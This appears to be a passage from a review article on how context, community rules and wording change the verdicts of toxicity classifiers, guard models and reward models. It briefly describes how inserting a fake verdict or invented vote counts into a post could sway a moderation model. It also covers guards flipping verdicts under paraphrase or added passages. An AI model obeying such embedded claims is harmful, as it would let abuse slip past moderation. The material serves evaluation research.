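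So context does not consistently make messages look better or worse. "Great argument!" is friendly on its own and sarcastic after a comment that calls someone stupid, whereas a tweet full of swearing may seem hostile on its own and friendly once readers know it was sent between friends. A reward model or classifier would be justified in changing its scores to match readers' judgments in both cases.

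### Why classifiers learn to ignore the thread

Pavlopoulos and colleagues also trained classifiers with and without the parent comment and found that including it did not consistently improve performance. The classifiers built on BERT, a language model they adapted for the task, had AUCs between 0.73 and 0.76 with or without the parent comment.

This happens because few comments need their parent to be labeled correctly. Training lowers the average error over all comments. If the right label depends on the parent for 5 comments in 100, a classifier that ignores the parent can still get the other 95 right. To get those five right, it would have to learn when the parent matters from only a few examples, and it could also learn accidental patterns from the parents of the other 95. Toxic comments were scarce too, with only about 90 in each training set even when the labels came from raters who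 saw the context. A test set with the same mix hides the failure, because the comments that the classifier gets wrong barely affect its overall score.

Xenos and colleagues pasted the parent comment in front of each comment before sending it to Perspective API. This made no visible difference to the error over the whole collection, but it clearly reduced the error among comments whose share of toxic votes had moved by at least 0.2 when raters saw the parent.

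Their remedy is to gather more context-sensitive comments. They trained a model to predict how much context would change a comment's score, with an AUC of 0.80, and used it to pick 250 comments from a pool of two million. These included clearly more context-sensitive comments than a random 250. The model saw only the comment, and adding the parent comment in simple ways didn't improve it. Apparently one can often tell from a comment alone that it needs context, which could help a platform decide when a moderator should open the thread.

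### Language models shown the parent comment

A language model can read a thread without special training, so it might make better use of the parent comment. *"You" Is Not Toxic* (Yue, 2026) tested this on 1.25 million comments from the news sites that Xenos and colleagues used. Seven models labelled comments alone, then labelled the replies again with the parent shown. Claude Haiku 5.5 and the open model Qwen2.5-7B labelled the whole set, and the other five a 5% sample.

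People who saw the parent were more lenient. On the comments from Xenos's study, they called 1.2% of replies toxic, against 7.2% for the original raters. These were different people on a different crowdsourcing platform, so context may not explain the whole gap. (The drop of 6 points is also slightly more than the 5.3% of labels that Xenos and colleagues report as changed, so the two papers probably treat borderline votes differently.)

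Haiku flagged about 19% of the replies that the crowd considered harmless when given the replies alone, and 27.5% when also given the parent comment. These crowd labels came from people who hadn't seen the parent comment. People who had seen it called even fewer replies toxic, so using their labels would be unlikely to improve Haiku's result.

Much of the error comes from the word "you". When Haiku saw comments without their threads, it flagged 12% of the harmless ones with no "you" and 51% of those with four or more. A single human rater flagged 6% and 10%, respectively. Haiku called "You're lecturing a fence post" toxic but not "They're lecturing a fence post". Replies deeper in a thread address someone more often, so the share of comments Haiku labels toxic rises by 0.93 percentage points with each level of reply, while the share the crowd labels toxic falls by 0.12 points.

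Among replies, showing Haiku the parent comment increased the error in this slope from 1.29 points per level to 1.59, although the parent ought to help by showing that "you" is merely the person being answered. When Haiku saw comments alone, changing "you" to "they" removed two-thirds of the error. With the parent shown, making the change in both the parent and the reply removed only a quarter of it, so Haiku must also react to something else about people answering each other. In a test without the parent, telling Haiku that addressing someone isn't toxic in itself made the error larger.

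People and models also moved in opposite directions on replies to toxic comments. Yue measured this with a risk ratio:

$$RR = \frac{P(\text{reply toxic} \mid \text{parent toxic})}{P(\text{reply toxic} \mid \text{parent not toxic})}$$

On Xenos's comments, the ratio was 2.48 for raters who saw only the replies and 3.36 for raters who also saw the parent comments. When the models were shown the parent comments, the ratio fell from 1.46 to 1.24 for Haiku and from 1.70 to 0.98 for Qwen. The increase among human raters is uncertain because those who saw the parent comments called only about 120 replies toxic. The decrease among models is more certain, since all seven models showed it in the larger news collection.

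Contrast seems to be part of the explanation. When shown the parent comment, Haiku flagged 73% of toxic replies to civil comments and 69% of toxic replies to toxic ones. Qwen flagged 27% and 17%. Neither gap appeared when the models saw the replies alone. The models apparently judge an insult as milder when it follows another insult, so they would miss more abuse in the most abusive threads.

### Retrieved documents, which should change nothing

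A parent comment is evidence about what a reply means, unlike the encyclopaedia passages that She et al. added to harmful queries. Those passages changed 10.9% of guard models' verdicts on average, with rates from 3% to 24% across models. Llama Guard 4 changed its verdicts most often, and about 90% of its changes went from right to wrong, so it missed roughly 19 percentage points more of the harmful queries with the passages than without them.

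A guard model that is stable on one task may not be stable on another. When the models judged a chatbot's responses, between 5% and 15% of verdicts changed, and Llama Guard 4 was the most stable of the three Llama Guard models. In a manual check of 150 of these changed verdicts, 64% had gone from right to wrong.

They also ran the test on 1,569 harmless queries from benchmarks of requests that models tend to refuse by mistake. The verdict changed in about 14% of cases, but this time only a third of the changes went from right to wrong. The passages mostly pushed verdicts towards "safe", so the guards missed more of the harmful queries and raised fewer false alarms on the harmless ones. The experiment doesn't show why, but the researchers suggest that guards either associate informational text with safe content or fall back on "safe" when the input gets complicated.

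Simple fixes did little. Letting one guard reason for longer lowered its flip rate by about 0.5 points on queries and 1.5 on responses. Telling the guards to ignore retrieved documents lowered the flip rate on queries for three of the five, but for four of the five, new errors made up a larger share of the remaining changes. An operator who tracked only the flip rate could miss this shift and conclude that the guards had improved.

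### Verdicts that change with the wording

Guard models can also change their verdict when only the wording of a message changes, with no text around it. *Guarding the Meaning* (Pinneri and Louizos, 2025) describes a guard that scored two chatbot refusals for safety. It gave "I am sorry, I cannot answer that" a score of 0.98 and "I cannot engage in unsafe conversations" a score of 0.41, so it classified the second refusal as unsafe.

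One study tested six open guard models on sets of paraphrases and counted how often at least one paraphrase got a different verdict from the original response. This happened less than 1% of the time when the original had a safety score of 0.75 or more, but 36 to 75% of the time when it scored 0.25 or less, so rewording often made a clearly unsafe response look safe.

The second range is less alarming than it looks. Few responses probably fell into this group, since the rates are simple fractions such as 50%, 60% and 75%. The "at least one" test is also hard to pass. If each of ten paraphrases had an independent 5% chance of changing the verdict, about 40% of the sets would fail.

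Some of the paraphrases changed the meaning too. The same small language model wrote and checked them, and on a standard set of sentence pairs, only 64% of the pairs it accepted were close in meaning. For example, it accepted "Prevent any unauthorized access" as a paraphrase of "Don't let anyone in". A guard that scores a message and its paraphrase differently may therefore be correct. Pinneri and Louizos could raise the checker's precision above 90%, but only with a setting that rejected nearly all the true paraphrases.

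Their remedy is to train the guard to give every paraphrase in a set the same score. The guard first scores all $n$ paraphrases. A formula turns those scores into one target $\hat{p}$, and training then reduces the average distance from it:

$$L = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} |p_i - \hat{p}|$$

This needs no human labels, but the results depend heavily on the target score. Using the average as the target made the guards more consistent partly by shifting all scores towards "safe", and their accuracy fell. Pinneri and Louizos therefore chose the target according to how the scores were distributed. If a few paraphrases scored much safer than the rest, they used the 25th percentile, which is close to the less safe majority. If a few scored much less safe, they used the 75th. If the scores were roughly symmetrical, they used the 40th, which errs slightly towards caution.

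With these targets, flip rates fell by 58% on average. Accuracy on a separate safety benchmark rose for five of the six models, with an average gain of about 1.6 percentage points. Results were more mixed on styles the guards hadn't trained on, such as legal language and pirate talk. Three of the six models became more likely to change their verdicts on clearly safe responses.

A model can also be consistent but inaccurate. After training, the smaller ShieldGemma model had the lowest flip rate of the six, at 6.5%, but was only 49% accurate. Developers could presumably use the method to treat an SAE sentence and its AAE version as paraphrases, which might help with the dialect penalties described earlier. But applying it to a reclaimed slur from two different speakers would do harm, because the verdicts ought to differ.

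### Measuring a community effect against this background

These experiments show how often verdicts change when nobody has said anything about a community.

| What changed | Judges | Verdicts that changed | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (a later run on the same comments) | Claude Haiku 5.5 | 2.4% | Yue |
| Harmless passages added to harmful queries | Five guard models | 3 to 24% | She and colleagues |
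| Wording of clearly safe responses | Six guard models | Under 1%, for at least one paraphrase | Pinneri and Louizos |
| Wording of clearly unsafe responses | Six guard models | 36 to 75%, for at least one paraphrase | Pinneri and Louizos |

An experiment that tests the effect of naming the forum a message came from needs a control that adds neutral text to the same messages, much as Kim and colleagues used typos as a control for dialect. If naming the forum changed 12% of a guard's verdicts and an unrelated sentence of the same length changed 11%, the forum's name would explain very little. The direction of the changes helps, because random changes tend to cancel out, but it isn't enough. The Wikipedia passages also pushed verdicts in one direction, and they had nothing to do with any community.

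### Whether toxicity belongs to the text at all

In *Toxicity Is a Property of Communicative Events* (first posted in 2025 and revised in 2026), Berezin, Farahbakhsh and Crespi reject the assumption in all these studies that a message has a right label, which context can help to find. They argue that a string of words has no toxicity of its own. Toxicity arises when a particular audience, in a particular context, sees a message as breaking a norm and feels stress as a result. An obscene insult in Chinese isn't toxic to a recipient who can't read Chinese, and a kindly meant joke can be toxic to its recipient.

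Formally, an event $e_a$ consists of a message $x$, a context $C$ and an audience $a$. Its toxicity is

$$\tau(e_a) = g\big(\nu(e_a), \sigma(e_a)\big)$$

where $\nu$ is how far the audience thinks the message breaks a norm and $\sigma$ is how much stress it causes, both on a scale from 0 to 1. The function $g$ can be any rule that never falls when either quantity rises and gives zero when either is zero, such as multiplying the two. For a group, Berezin and colleagues suggest a weighted average over its members.

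The weight given to each group of readers greatly affects a post's toxicity score. Suppose a post scores 0.9 for norm violation and 0.8 for stress among the people it targets, and 0.1 for both among everyone else. Multiplying the two scores gives 0.72 for the targets and 0.01 for the others. If the targets are a tenth of the readers, the post's toxicity is 0.08 when every reader counts equally and 0.37 when the two groups count equally.

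This account explains why the same tweet can deserve different verdicts in different threads, but it doesn't make every change of verdict acceptable. Berezin and colleagues want tests to check that verdicts change when the context does and stay the same when only the wording changes.

A moderation rule still needs a more stable basis for judging toxicity than how each reader feels. A platform often has to decide about a post before it knows who will read it, and the same post may reach friends, targets and strangers. Users need to know in advance what they may write, and a reviewer who hears an appeal needs to look at the same thing as the first moderator.

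The definition also gives prejudiced audiences too much power. Sap and colleagues found that people with racist beliefs were more likely to rate AAE posts as toxic. If such readers feel that AAE breaks their forum's norms and find it stressful, a harmless AAE post is toxic for that audience. Berezin and colleagues say that their framework describes how people interpret a message, not whether they are right to, and that a platform should decide separately how to respond. The distinction is fair, but it leaves the platform with the hard part of deciding whose stress should count.

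They do accept that the audience is often unknown, and they ask developers to state whose reaction a system estimates and which norms it assumes. With this stated, the two positions are closer than they seem. The stable object can be the message plus a fixed record of the context relevant under the rule, such as the parent comment. Two moderators with the same record should then reach the same verdict, and nothing outside the record should affect it.

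Collecting that record for every message would be expensive, but the human studies suggest starting with messages that look abusive on their own. A moderator who opened the thread only for the 18% of tweets in Menini's study that looked abusive alone would have covered 81% of the labels that changed with context, but missed the 199 tweets that looked harmless until people read what came before them.

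## Moderation models given a community's name, rules or country

Moderators would leave up the comment "You look like a scarecrow on its day off" in a forum where people post photos and ask to be mocked, but would remove it from a forum about job interview clothes that bans personal remarks. *PluRule* (Kachwala, Truong and colleagues, 2026) gives a real example from Reddit, where each forum sets its own rules. The forum r/RoastMe encourages jokes about people's looks that would break the rules of most other forums.

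If a mockery forum allows a comment that an interview forum would remove, a judge that isn't given the forum's name will reach the same verdict for both and be wrong in one. Naming the forum lets the judge get both right, but the judge could also get both wrong, by removing the comment from the mockery forum and leaving it in the interview forum. A change of verdict is therefore an improvement only if it goes in the direction the community would choose.

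### Naming a country, or giving the judge a role

In *Hate Personified*, Masud, Singh and colleagues (2024) tested the effect of naming a country. They used 1,580 English posts that people in each of five countries (the US, Australia, the UK, South Africa and Singapore) had labelled as hateful or not. They asked FlanT5-XXL and GPT-3.5 whether the posts were hateful, with and without an opening sentence such as "The following statement was made in Singapore", and compared the answers with the labels from that country.

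Naming the country increased FlanT5-XXL's agreement with local labellers in all five countries. GPT-3.5 agreed less with labellers in South Africa and Singapore than with those in the three Western countries, even when the prompt named the country. Both models are now very old, so the study's design is more interesting than its scores.

The design is good because the post stays the same and each country has its own correct answers. But the added sentence describes where someone made the statement, while the labels come from people who read it. "People in Singapore will read this statement" would have matched the labels better. It would also help to know whether naming the wrong country raises agreement just as much.

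Besides country cues, which give the judge information about the text, Masud and colleagues tried giving the judge a role, with prompts that began "Suppose you are a person who is...". GPT-3.5 labelled 46% of the posts hateful as a man, 54% as a woman and 58% as a non-binary person. Its agreement with the majority label (Cohen's kappa) was 0.61 as a liberal and 0.48 as a conservative. The role affected the verdicts, but the study compared them only with the majority of all labellers, so we can't tell whether real conservatives would have given the same answers.

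Other prompts included someone else's verdict on the post. When the prompt included a person's judgement that a post was non-hateful, FlanT5-XXL classified at most 3% of posts as hateful, whoever that person was. Invented vote counts also influenced both models' classifications. A user could exploit this by writing in a post that nobody had found it hateful, and Masud and colleagues advise moderators to keep unchecked numbers out of the prompt.

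Giving a model a role can also produce differences in verdicts that no groups of people would show. *Hateful Person or Hateful Model?* (Yuan, Nie and colleagues, 2025) assigned four small open models each of the 16 Myers-Briggs personality types. One model, Qwen2.5-7B, gave different verdicts under ENFP and ESFP, which differ in a single trait, on 63% of 20,620 tweets that people had labelled as hateful or offensive.

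In the ESFP role, the model's internal score for "yes, this is hate speech" was higher than its score for "no" on every tweet. It must therefore have called all of them hateful, and the 63% is the share that it called harmless in the other role. The ESFP role seems to have stopped the model from distinguishing between tweets, rather than given it a strongly opposed point of view.

Yuan and colleagues also had 293 people label 20 posts and state their own personality type. People whose type included the "Feeling" trait tended to call more posts hateful. In the models, the opposite trait, "Thinking", increased confidence that a post was hateful. The human pattern is uncertain because each type had only about 18 people on average, but the comparison gives no support for using an assigned role as a substitute for a group's opinion. Describing the audience seems safer than asking the model to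 impersonate one of its members.

### What a forum's name adds

On Reddit, researchers can compare a model's judgments with what each forum's moderators did. In *Decoding the Rule Book*, Kim, Beniwal and colleagues (2025) used comments from 97 forums, and moderators had removed about half of the comments. They asked ChatGPT whether moderators would delete each comment, first without naming the forum and then naming it.

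Giving ChatGPT the community's name helped it tell removed comments from the rest. Its AUC rose from 0.59 to 0.72 and its F1 from 0.56 to 0.70. The F1 gain alone would not be convincing, because flagging every comment in a balanced sample would score 0.67. The name made almost no difference to the guard model Llama Guard 2, which had an F1 of 0.17 without it and 0.18 with it.

Giving ChatGPT the forum's official rules brought no further improvement overall, with an F1 of 0.68 and an AUC of 0.63. Kim and colleagues suggest that ChatGPT already recognises the most common violations, such as insults and spam, and that written rules often leave out the criteria moderators use. A simpler possibility is that ChatGPT was asked whether the text was prohibited when it was given the rules, but whether moderators would delete it when it was given the forum's name, and moderators don't delete everything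 their rules prohibit. The rules did help in some forums, raising the F1 from 0.32 to 0.48 in r/fantasyfootball and from 0.57 to 0.70 in r/Games.

A forum's name helps models less when the task is to predict what its members like. For *VASTU*, Goyal, Zhan and colleagues (2026) collected 75,000 comments from 15 Reddit forums. Half had scores in the top 5% for their forum, and the other half were in the bottom 70%. Models had to tell the two groups apart first from the comment alone, then with the forum's name and description, and then with the parent comment as well.

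| Model (AUC) | Comment only | With forum name and description | With parent comment too |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, prompted | 0.56 | 0.57 | 0.59 |
| GPT-4o, prompted | 0.58 | 0.61 | 0.62 |
| GPT-5-mini, prompted | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.55 |
| Gemma-3-4B, trained on the task | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.71 |
| Qwen3-4B, trained on the task | 0.64 | 0.65 | 0.70 |

The name and description added between 0.01 and 0.03 for every model. The parent comment added 0.05 for the trained models but only 0.01 or 0.02 for the prompted ones. The trained models may gain less from the name than from the parent comment because they have already learned what these forums' users like and can often infer the forum from the topic, but not what a comment was replying to.

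These figures may understate how much the prompted models gain from the name. Goyal and colleagues say their basic prompt already includes the forum's description, and its scores are the same as those in the comment-only column.

They also report that prompted models missed over 80% of the comments that communities valued. They attribute this to the models' generic idea of quality, and the errors they reviewed do include profane jokes and short replies that a model marked down as low effort. But the prompt asked whether a comment was in the top 5% for its forum, and half of the comments being tested were. A model that applied "top 5%" literally would answer no nearly every time, so the high miss rate is partly due to the prompt's wording.

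The forums had different preferences. In a model built on measurable features of the text, polite and supportive language was the strongest predictor of a comment's popularity in advice forums, but it predicted slightly lower popularity in gaming, science and politics forums. Talking about oneself predicted higher popularity in advice forums and lower popularity in science forums. A reward model trained on pooled votes would average these preferences unless it could tell the forums apart.

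### Applying the written rules of 2,000 forums

PluRule is the largest test of written rules, covering 1,989 Reddit forums, 2,885 rules and nine languages. Kachwala and colleagues searched Reddit's archives for moderators' replies such as "Your comment violates Rule 2" and matched each reply to one of the forum's rules. They paired each offending comment with another from the same discussion that no moderator had replied to. For each comment, a model receives the forum's description and full list of rules, then picks either the rule the comment breaks or "No rules broken".

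Kachwala and colleagues found that GPT-5.2 got at most 57.7% right, only slightly better than the 50% it would get by always answering "No rules broken". The open Qwen3-VL models scored between 37% and 52%. OpenAI has since replaced GPT-5.2 with several stronger models.

That comparison slightly understates GPT-5.2's performance. The trivial baseline never catches a violation, whereas GPT-5.2 picked the exact rule for 43.3% of the offending comments, usually from a list of several rules. Kachwala and colleagues describe the results as worse when they counted offending comments twice as heavily as the others. GPT-5.2's score did fall, to 52.9%, but the baseline's fell further, to 33.3%, so GPT-5.2's lead grew from about 8 points to about 20.

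Its false alarms are a bigger problem in practice. GPT-5.2 flagged 27.9% of the acceptable comments as breaking a rule. According to Kim and colleagues, Reddit moderators typically remove about 5% of comments. At that rate, 1,000 comments would include 50 violations, and GPT-5.2 would identify the right rule for about 22 of them while wrongly flagging about 265 of the other 950. The real number of false alarms would probably be lower, because PluRule deliberately uses acceptable comments that have low vote scores and are close to the violations in the thread. Some of these comments may also be violations that moderators missed.

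PluRule also makes the models look worse by requiring them to choose the exact rule the moderator cited. In one example from r/santamonica, a forum about the Californian city, a user tells another that they "must work for Dell" and then insults Dell. The moderator cited a rule against calling people paid shills, but GPT-5.2 chose the rule about respecting other users. PluRule counts this as an error, though either rule would have led to the same removal. The example illustrates a criticism made in *GMP* (Dong, She and colleagues, 2026) that moderation benchmarks assume a post can break only one rule at a time.

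GPT-5.2 did well on rules about civility (69%), language (66%) and self-promotion (63%), but fell below the 50% baseline on several other types, including rules about evidence (47%), relevance (44%) and low effort (43%). Kachwala and colleagues interpret this as success with universal norms and failure with local ones. Civility and self-promotion rules are the most widespread, but across all rule types the correlation between how widespread a rule is and how well a model applies it was weak (0.11 to 0.40) and statistically significant for only one model. Another explanation is that an insult or an advertisement is visible in the comment itself, whereas "low effort" is a matter of taste even within one forum.

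PluRule also can't show how much the rules help, because the models had them in every condition. Adding the thread, the original post and labels for who was speaking raised GPT-5.2's accuracy by 2.7 points. Testing the models with another forum's rules, or with none, would show more about the effect of community context. The rules may also differ a lot from those in force when the comments were written, because Kachwala and colleagues collected the rules in November 2025 and the comments are from before March 2023.

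### Learning from a forum's past decisions

If written rules leave out much of what moderators do, a model could learn from their past decisions instead. The SLM-Mod study (Zhan and colleagues, 2025) found that small language models trained on 15 Reddit forums moderated better than much larger models that were only prompted. VASTU's results for popular comments are similar, with a best AUC of 0.62 from prompting and 0.74 from ModernBERT, a far smaller model trained on the task.

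It is less clear that the training has to be specific to each forum. ModernBERT reached 0.73 when Goyal and colleagues trained a single version on all 15 forums together, so nearly all of its advantage came from training on Reddit votes in general. But the separate models each had much less data, which may hide some of the benefit of forum-specific training. The difference was larger for removals, which may well be because moderators' habits vary more between forums than readers' tastes do. Kim and colleagues' BERT classifiers had an average AUC of 0.90 when each was trained on its own forum and 0.80 when one was trained on 60 forums together.

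To find out what such classifiers learn, Kim and colleagues trained another type of model, one for each forum, that can also score short phrases. The table shows how strongly three forums' models associated the same phrase with removal, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Phrase | r/politics | r/Games | r/history |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Trump" | 0.58 | 1.00 | 0.93 |
| "holy shit" | 0.51 | 0.78 | 0.84 |
| "do you speak english" | 0.94 | 0.88 | 0.55 |

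Some of these differences are easy to explain. Trump is on topic in a politics forum but usually off topic in a games forum. Users of r/politics asked "do you speak english" to accuse each other of being Russian agents, so moderators there had a reason to remove it that moderators of r/history mostly didn't. In r/Games, the names of games and their makers also had high scores. Kim and colleagues read the comments and found that moderators had often removed criticism of game companies, which no one would expect from a rule about civility or low quality.

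A classifier can also learn moderation habits that moderators might not defend. Comments that complain about moderators are often removed from Reddit. Kim and colleagues had ChatGPT and Claude write 50 comments that used the word "mod" without criticising anyone, and 16 of 60 forum classifiers flagged all 50. In 16% of forums, moderators had removed over 90% of the real comments that contained the word.

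That second figure seems to come from a sample in which half of the comments were removals, so it overstates what happens on the site. If moderators remove 5% of all comments, a 90% removal rate in the balanced sample corresponds to these odds of removal in practice:

$$\frac{0.90}{0.10} \times \frac{0.05}{0.95} \approx 0.47$$

This is a removal rate of about 32%, which is still high, but most comments that mention a moderator would stay up. A classifier that flagged them all would be stricter than the people it learned from. A neutral mention of a moderator shouldn't change the verdict, even though the classifier learned this from the community's own decisions.

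A prompt can also include a forum's past moderation decisions, which avoids training a model for each forum. Mazzoni and Failla (2026), in *Benchmarking System One Models in Online Moderation*, tested two models, Jev and Laya, that pick an answer from a list and attach a probability to it. For each PluRule comment, they added the five most similar past comments from the same forum and the moderators' decisions on them. They used the same list of possible rules with and without these precedents, because a shorter list alone would have made the task easier. Precedents generally helped Jev choose the correct rule. They often changed how many violations Laya reported without making it better at finding them.

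Another option is to train a model to read rules. *Asking for It* (Samory, Pamfile and colleagues, 2026) trained small models on moderation decisions from Reddit and Lemmy, a similar site, to identify which of a community's rules a comment breaks. The models also worked well on communities and rules that were not in the training data. This approach would suit a new forum that has rules but no past decisions to train on, though it can't account for norms that nobody has written down.

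### How often one forum's moderators disagree

All these scores treat the moderators' decision as the right answer, but moderators of the same forum sometimes overrule each other. *The Gray Area* (Alipour, Phadke and colleagues, 2026) analysed 4.3 million decisions to approve or remove content in 24 Reddit forums over five years. It counted a case as disputed if at least two moderators, human or automated, took opposite actions on it.

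Disputed cases made up 13.5% of the actions. Alipour and colleagues describe this as one in seven cases, but each dispute involves at least two actions. So if the 13.5% counts actions, as stated, at most about 8% of the 3.7 million comments were in dispute. Disputes between humans alone made up 7.3% of the actions, or at most about 4% of the comments.

Many of the other disputes began with a bot's mistake. One filter, enforcing a ban on transgender topics, removed a comment because "entrenched" contains "tren". Alipour and colleagues report that 87% of disputes began with a bot and ended with a human. That figure probably covers only the cases that involved a bot, since it can't apply to all disputes if more than half of the disputed actions came from cases with only human moderators.

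Moderators may agree on fewer than 96% of comments, even though the log shows few disputes between humans. Most comments in the log probably never got a second opinion, and moderators don't reopen every decision they would have made differently. Measuring agreement properly would require several moderators to judge the same comments without seeing each other's verdicts. If two moderators of a forum agreed 85% of the time, a model that agreed with one of them 85% of the time would be doing as well as another moderator. The 24 forums had also chosen to publish their logs, and most were political or controversial, so other forums may have fewer disputes.

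Disagreement between humans explains only part of the models' poor results. Alipour and colleagues gave six language models the forum's name, description and rules, and asked them whether to approve or remove each comment. They report macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for approvals and removals, which is around 0.5 for random guesses. The best model, Llama 70B, scored about 0.51 on disputes between humans, which is close to guessing, and only 0.61 on human decisions that nobody had disputed.

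### The missing paired test

None of these experiments tests one judge on the same comment under two forum names and then compares each verdict with that of the named forum's own moderators. The table shows how close each experiment comes to doing this.

| Experiment | Same text in different communities? | Same judge? | Correct answers from each community? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Masud and colleagues | Yes, five countries | Yes | Yes |
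| Kim and colleagues, phrase scores | Yes, but only short phrases | No, one model per forum | No |
| Goyal and colleagues | No, only with and without its own forum | Yes | From its own forum only |
| Kachwala and colleagues | No, different comments in one forum | Yes | From its own forum only |

Getting the second forum's verdict is difficult, since most comments appear in only one forum. Researchers could ask several moderators from each of two forums to judge the same comments as if they had appeared in the moderators' own forum. Disagreement among moderators of the same forum would help show how much of the difference between forums is real. Researchers would then give the judge model each comment under each of the two forum names, and under an invented name as a control. Reddit crossposts, which are posts shared in several forums, could provide naturally occurring pairs, but PluRule excludes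 discussions of them.

Reddit's new tool, Rules Hub, lets moderators write rules in plain language and choose which ones a language model should enforce, according to the technology news site TNW (2026). Reddit's announcement, quoted by Social Media Today, says that a community can have the tool send a post to moderators for review, filter it or remove it. Android Authority (2026) reports that moderators from more than 700 communities tested Rules Hub, that new communities can already use it, and that Reddit planned a wider release later in 2026.

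Rules Hub will eventually replace the enforcement features of Automod, which Reddit forums now use to match keywords and text patterns. Reddit has promised not to change forums' current setups until it has tested the replacements with moderators. A language model would be unlikely to remove "entrenched" for containing "tren", so the change could prevent many of the most obvious errors in Alipour's logs. PluRule's evidence suggests more caution about letting a model remove posts for being irrelevant or low effort.

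Moderators can test a rule on older posts before turning it on and read logs of why the tool acted. A forum could use these tests to find rules that its moderators enforce differently from how they wrote them. It would then have to decide whether to change the rule or how moderators enforce it, especially if they have been removing comments about moderators.

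## What a context-dependent judge does to training, monitoring and comparison

Developers and operators use a judge's verdicts to train chatbots, select data, and choose which messages a moderator reads. The same bias can be harmless in one of these uses and serious in another.

### From a score difference to a trained chatbot

Developers usually train a chatbot to earn high scores without moving too far from a reference model, which is the chatbot as it was before this stage. Rafailov and colleagues write the goal for a prompt $x$ as

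$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \text{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

Here $\pi$ gives the chatbot's probability for each response, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ gives the reference model's. The KL term measures how far apart the two are. It is zero when they match and positive otherwise. The penalty $\beta$ sets the price of moving away. Now define

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y)/\beta}\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}{Z(x)}$$

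where $Z(x)$ is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. Substituting this into the goal turns it into $\beta \log Z(x) - \beta\, \text{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$. The chatbot can't affect the first term, and the second is largest when $\pi = \pi^*$, so $\pi^*$ is the optimum.

A prompt-level offset multiplies every response's term by the same factor. It multiplies $Z(x)$ by that factor too, so it cancels. A bonus on one response doesn't cancel. The odds between two responses are

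$$\frac{\pi^*(y_1 \mid x)}{\pi^*(y_2 \mid x)} = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_1 \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_2 \mid x)} \times \exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)}{\beta}\right)$$

so an extra $d$ on $y_1$ multiplies its odds by $\exp(d/\beta)$. With $d = 0.5$ and $\beta = 0.1$, that is $e^5$, or about 148. If the reference model produced two equally good answers equally often, one in SAE and one in AAE, a bonus of 0.5 for SAE would make the trained chatbot choose the SAE answer 99.3% of the time.

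The result depends heavily on $\beta$. *Back to Basics* (Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues, 2024) compared training methods with $\beta$ at 0.1, 0.25, 0.5 and 1.0. At those values, the same bonus of 0.5 would multiply the odds by about 148, 7.4, 2.7 and 1.6. The result also depends on the reward model's scale, because 0.5 is a large bonus if good and bad answers typically differ by 1 and a small one if they differ by 10. An AAE answer whose content earned 0.8 more than its rival's would still score higher overall. The formula also describes the end point of perfect training, while real training stops earlier and may never sample a rare response.

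Still, the formula shows which of the earlier findings matter most for training. Yang's score gaps for the same answer under two versions of a problem could cancel out entirely, but the lower scores that Mire and colleagues found for AAE replies to a fixed prompt would not. Demir and colleagues found that changing the race or gender in a prompt moved the margin between answers by 0.18 or 0.29 points. At $\beta = 0.1$, even these small shifts would multiply the odds of one answer over the other by about 6 or 18.

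### One threshold for every prompt

Offsets do not cancel out in some uses of reward scores, such as filtering training data by a fixed cutoff. In the earlier example, two answers score 2.0 and 1.0 after an SAE prompt, and 0.5 and -0.5 after the AAE version. A developer who keeps every answer above 0.8 as training data keeps both SAE examples and discards both AAE ones. The next chatbot is then trained on no AAE prompts, even though the reward model ranked the answers identically in both dialects.

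*RAFT* (2023) avoids this by generating several answers to each prompt and training on the highest-scoring one, so every prompt contributes one example, whatever its offset. Average reward by user group has the same weakness as the single threshold, so a dashboard that reported it could show a gap in quality where none exists.

Developers apply single filters to huge collections of text. In *Data Caricatures*, Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025) tested 16 filters for choosing pretraining data, the text from which a language model first learns. Most were more likely to keep Standard American English than African American English. One of the simplest filters is the list of blocked words used to build C4, a large collection of web pages. According to the published counts, the list removed 37% of the documents that a dialect tool had classed as African American English, but only about 8% of all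 documents.

This filter uses a word list rather than a learned judge, and the 37% figure is unreliable because the dialect tool makes many mistakes. Three AAE speakers with training in linguistics checked texts from each of the tool's probability bands and found identifiable AAE features in at most 45% of the texts in any band. Many of the others were lists of search terms and musicians' names. Some of the removals may also have been justified, since the same speakers considered a good share of the AAE texts the filter kept inappropriate for a language model to produce. But every chatbot and reward model built on the collection is trained without the text a filter removes at this stage.

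### Unequal false alarms in monitoring

A safety classifier's errors do damage by adding up over many messages. Suppose two communities each post 10,000 harmless messages and 100 harmful ones. The classifier catches 90% of the harmful messages in both, but it wrongly flags harmless messages more often in one community than in the other.

| | Community A | Community B |
|---|---|---|
| False-positive rate | 5% | 10% |
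| Harmless messages flagged | 500 | 1,000 |
| Harmful messages flagged | 90 | 90 |
| Share of flags that are correct | 15% | 8% |

If errors are independent, a member of community A who posts ten harmless messages has a 40% chance of at least one wrongful flag, and a member of B has a 65% chance. About 1% of messages in each community are harmful, but 5.8% of A's messages and 10.8% of B's are flagged, so anyone who measured harm by counting flags would conclude that B is nearly twice as harmful.

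The false alarms can also leave B less protected. Suppose moderators have time to read 590 flags from each community, in no particular order. They read all of A's flags and find its 90 harmful messages. In B they read just over half of the flags and find about 49. Moderators therefore catch less of the harm in B, even though the classifier detects harm equally well in both communities.

A low share of correct flags doesn't prove that the classifier is biased, however. If B had the same 5% false-positive rate as A but only 50 harmful messages, it would have 500 wrongful flags and 45 correct ones, and again only 8% of its flags would be correct. To tell these cases apart, an operator needs to measure the false-positive rate, which requires labelling some messages that the classifier didn't flag.

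### Pooled raters and the Borda count

A reward model can also treat communities badly because its inputs don't identify which community a rater belongs to. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a rater's choice but isn't among the reward model's inputs. The rater's community is usually hidden context, because developers pool everyone's choices.

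They prove that standard training on pooled choices ranks responses by their Borda count, named after a voting rule. For a response $a$ from a set $\mathcal{A}$, it is the average probability that a rater prefers $a$ to a response from the set:

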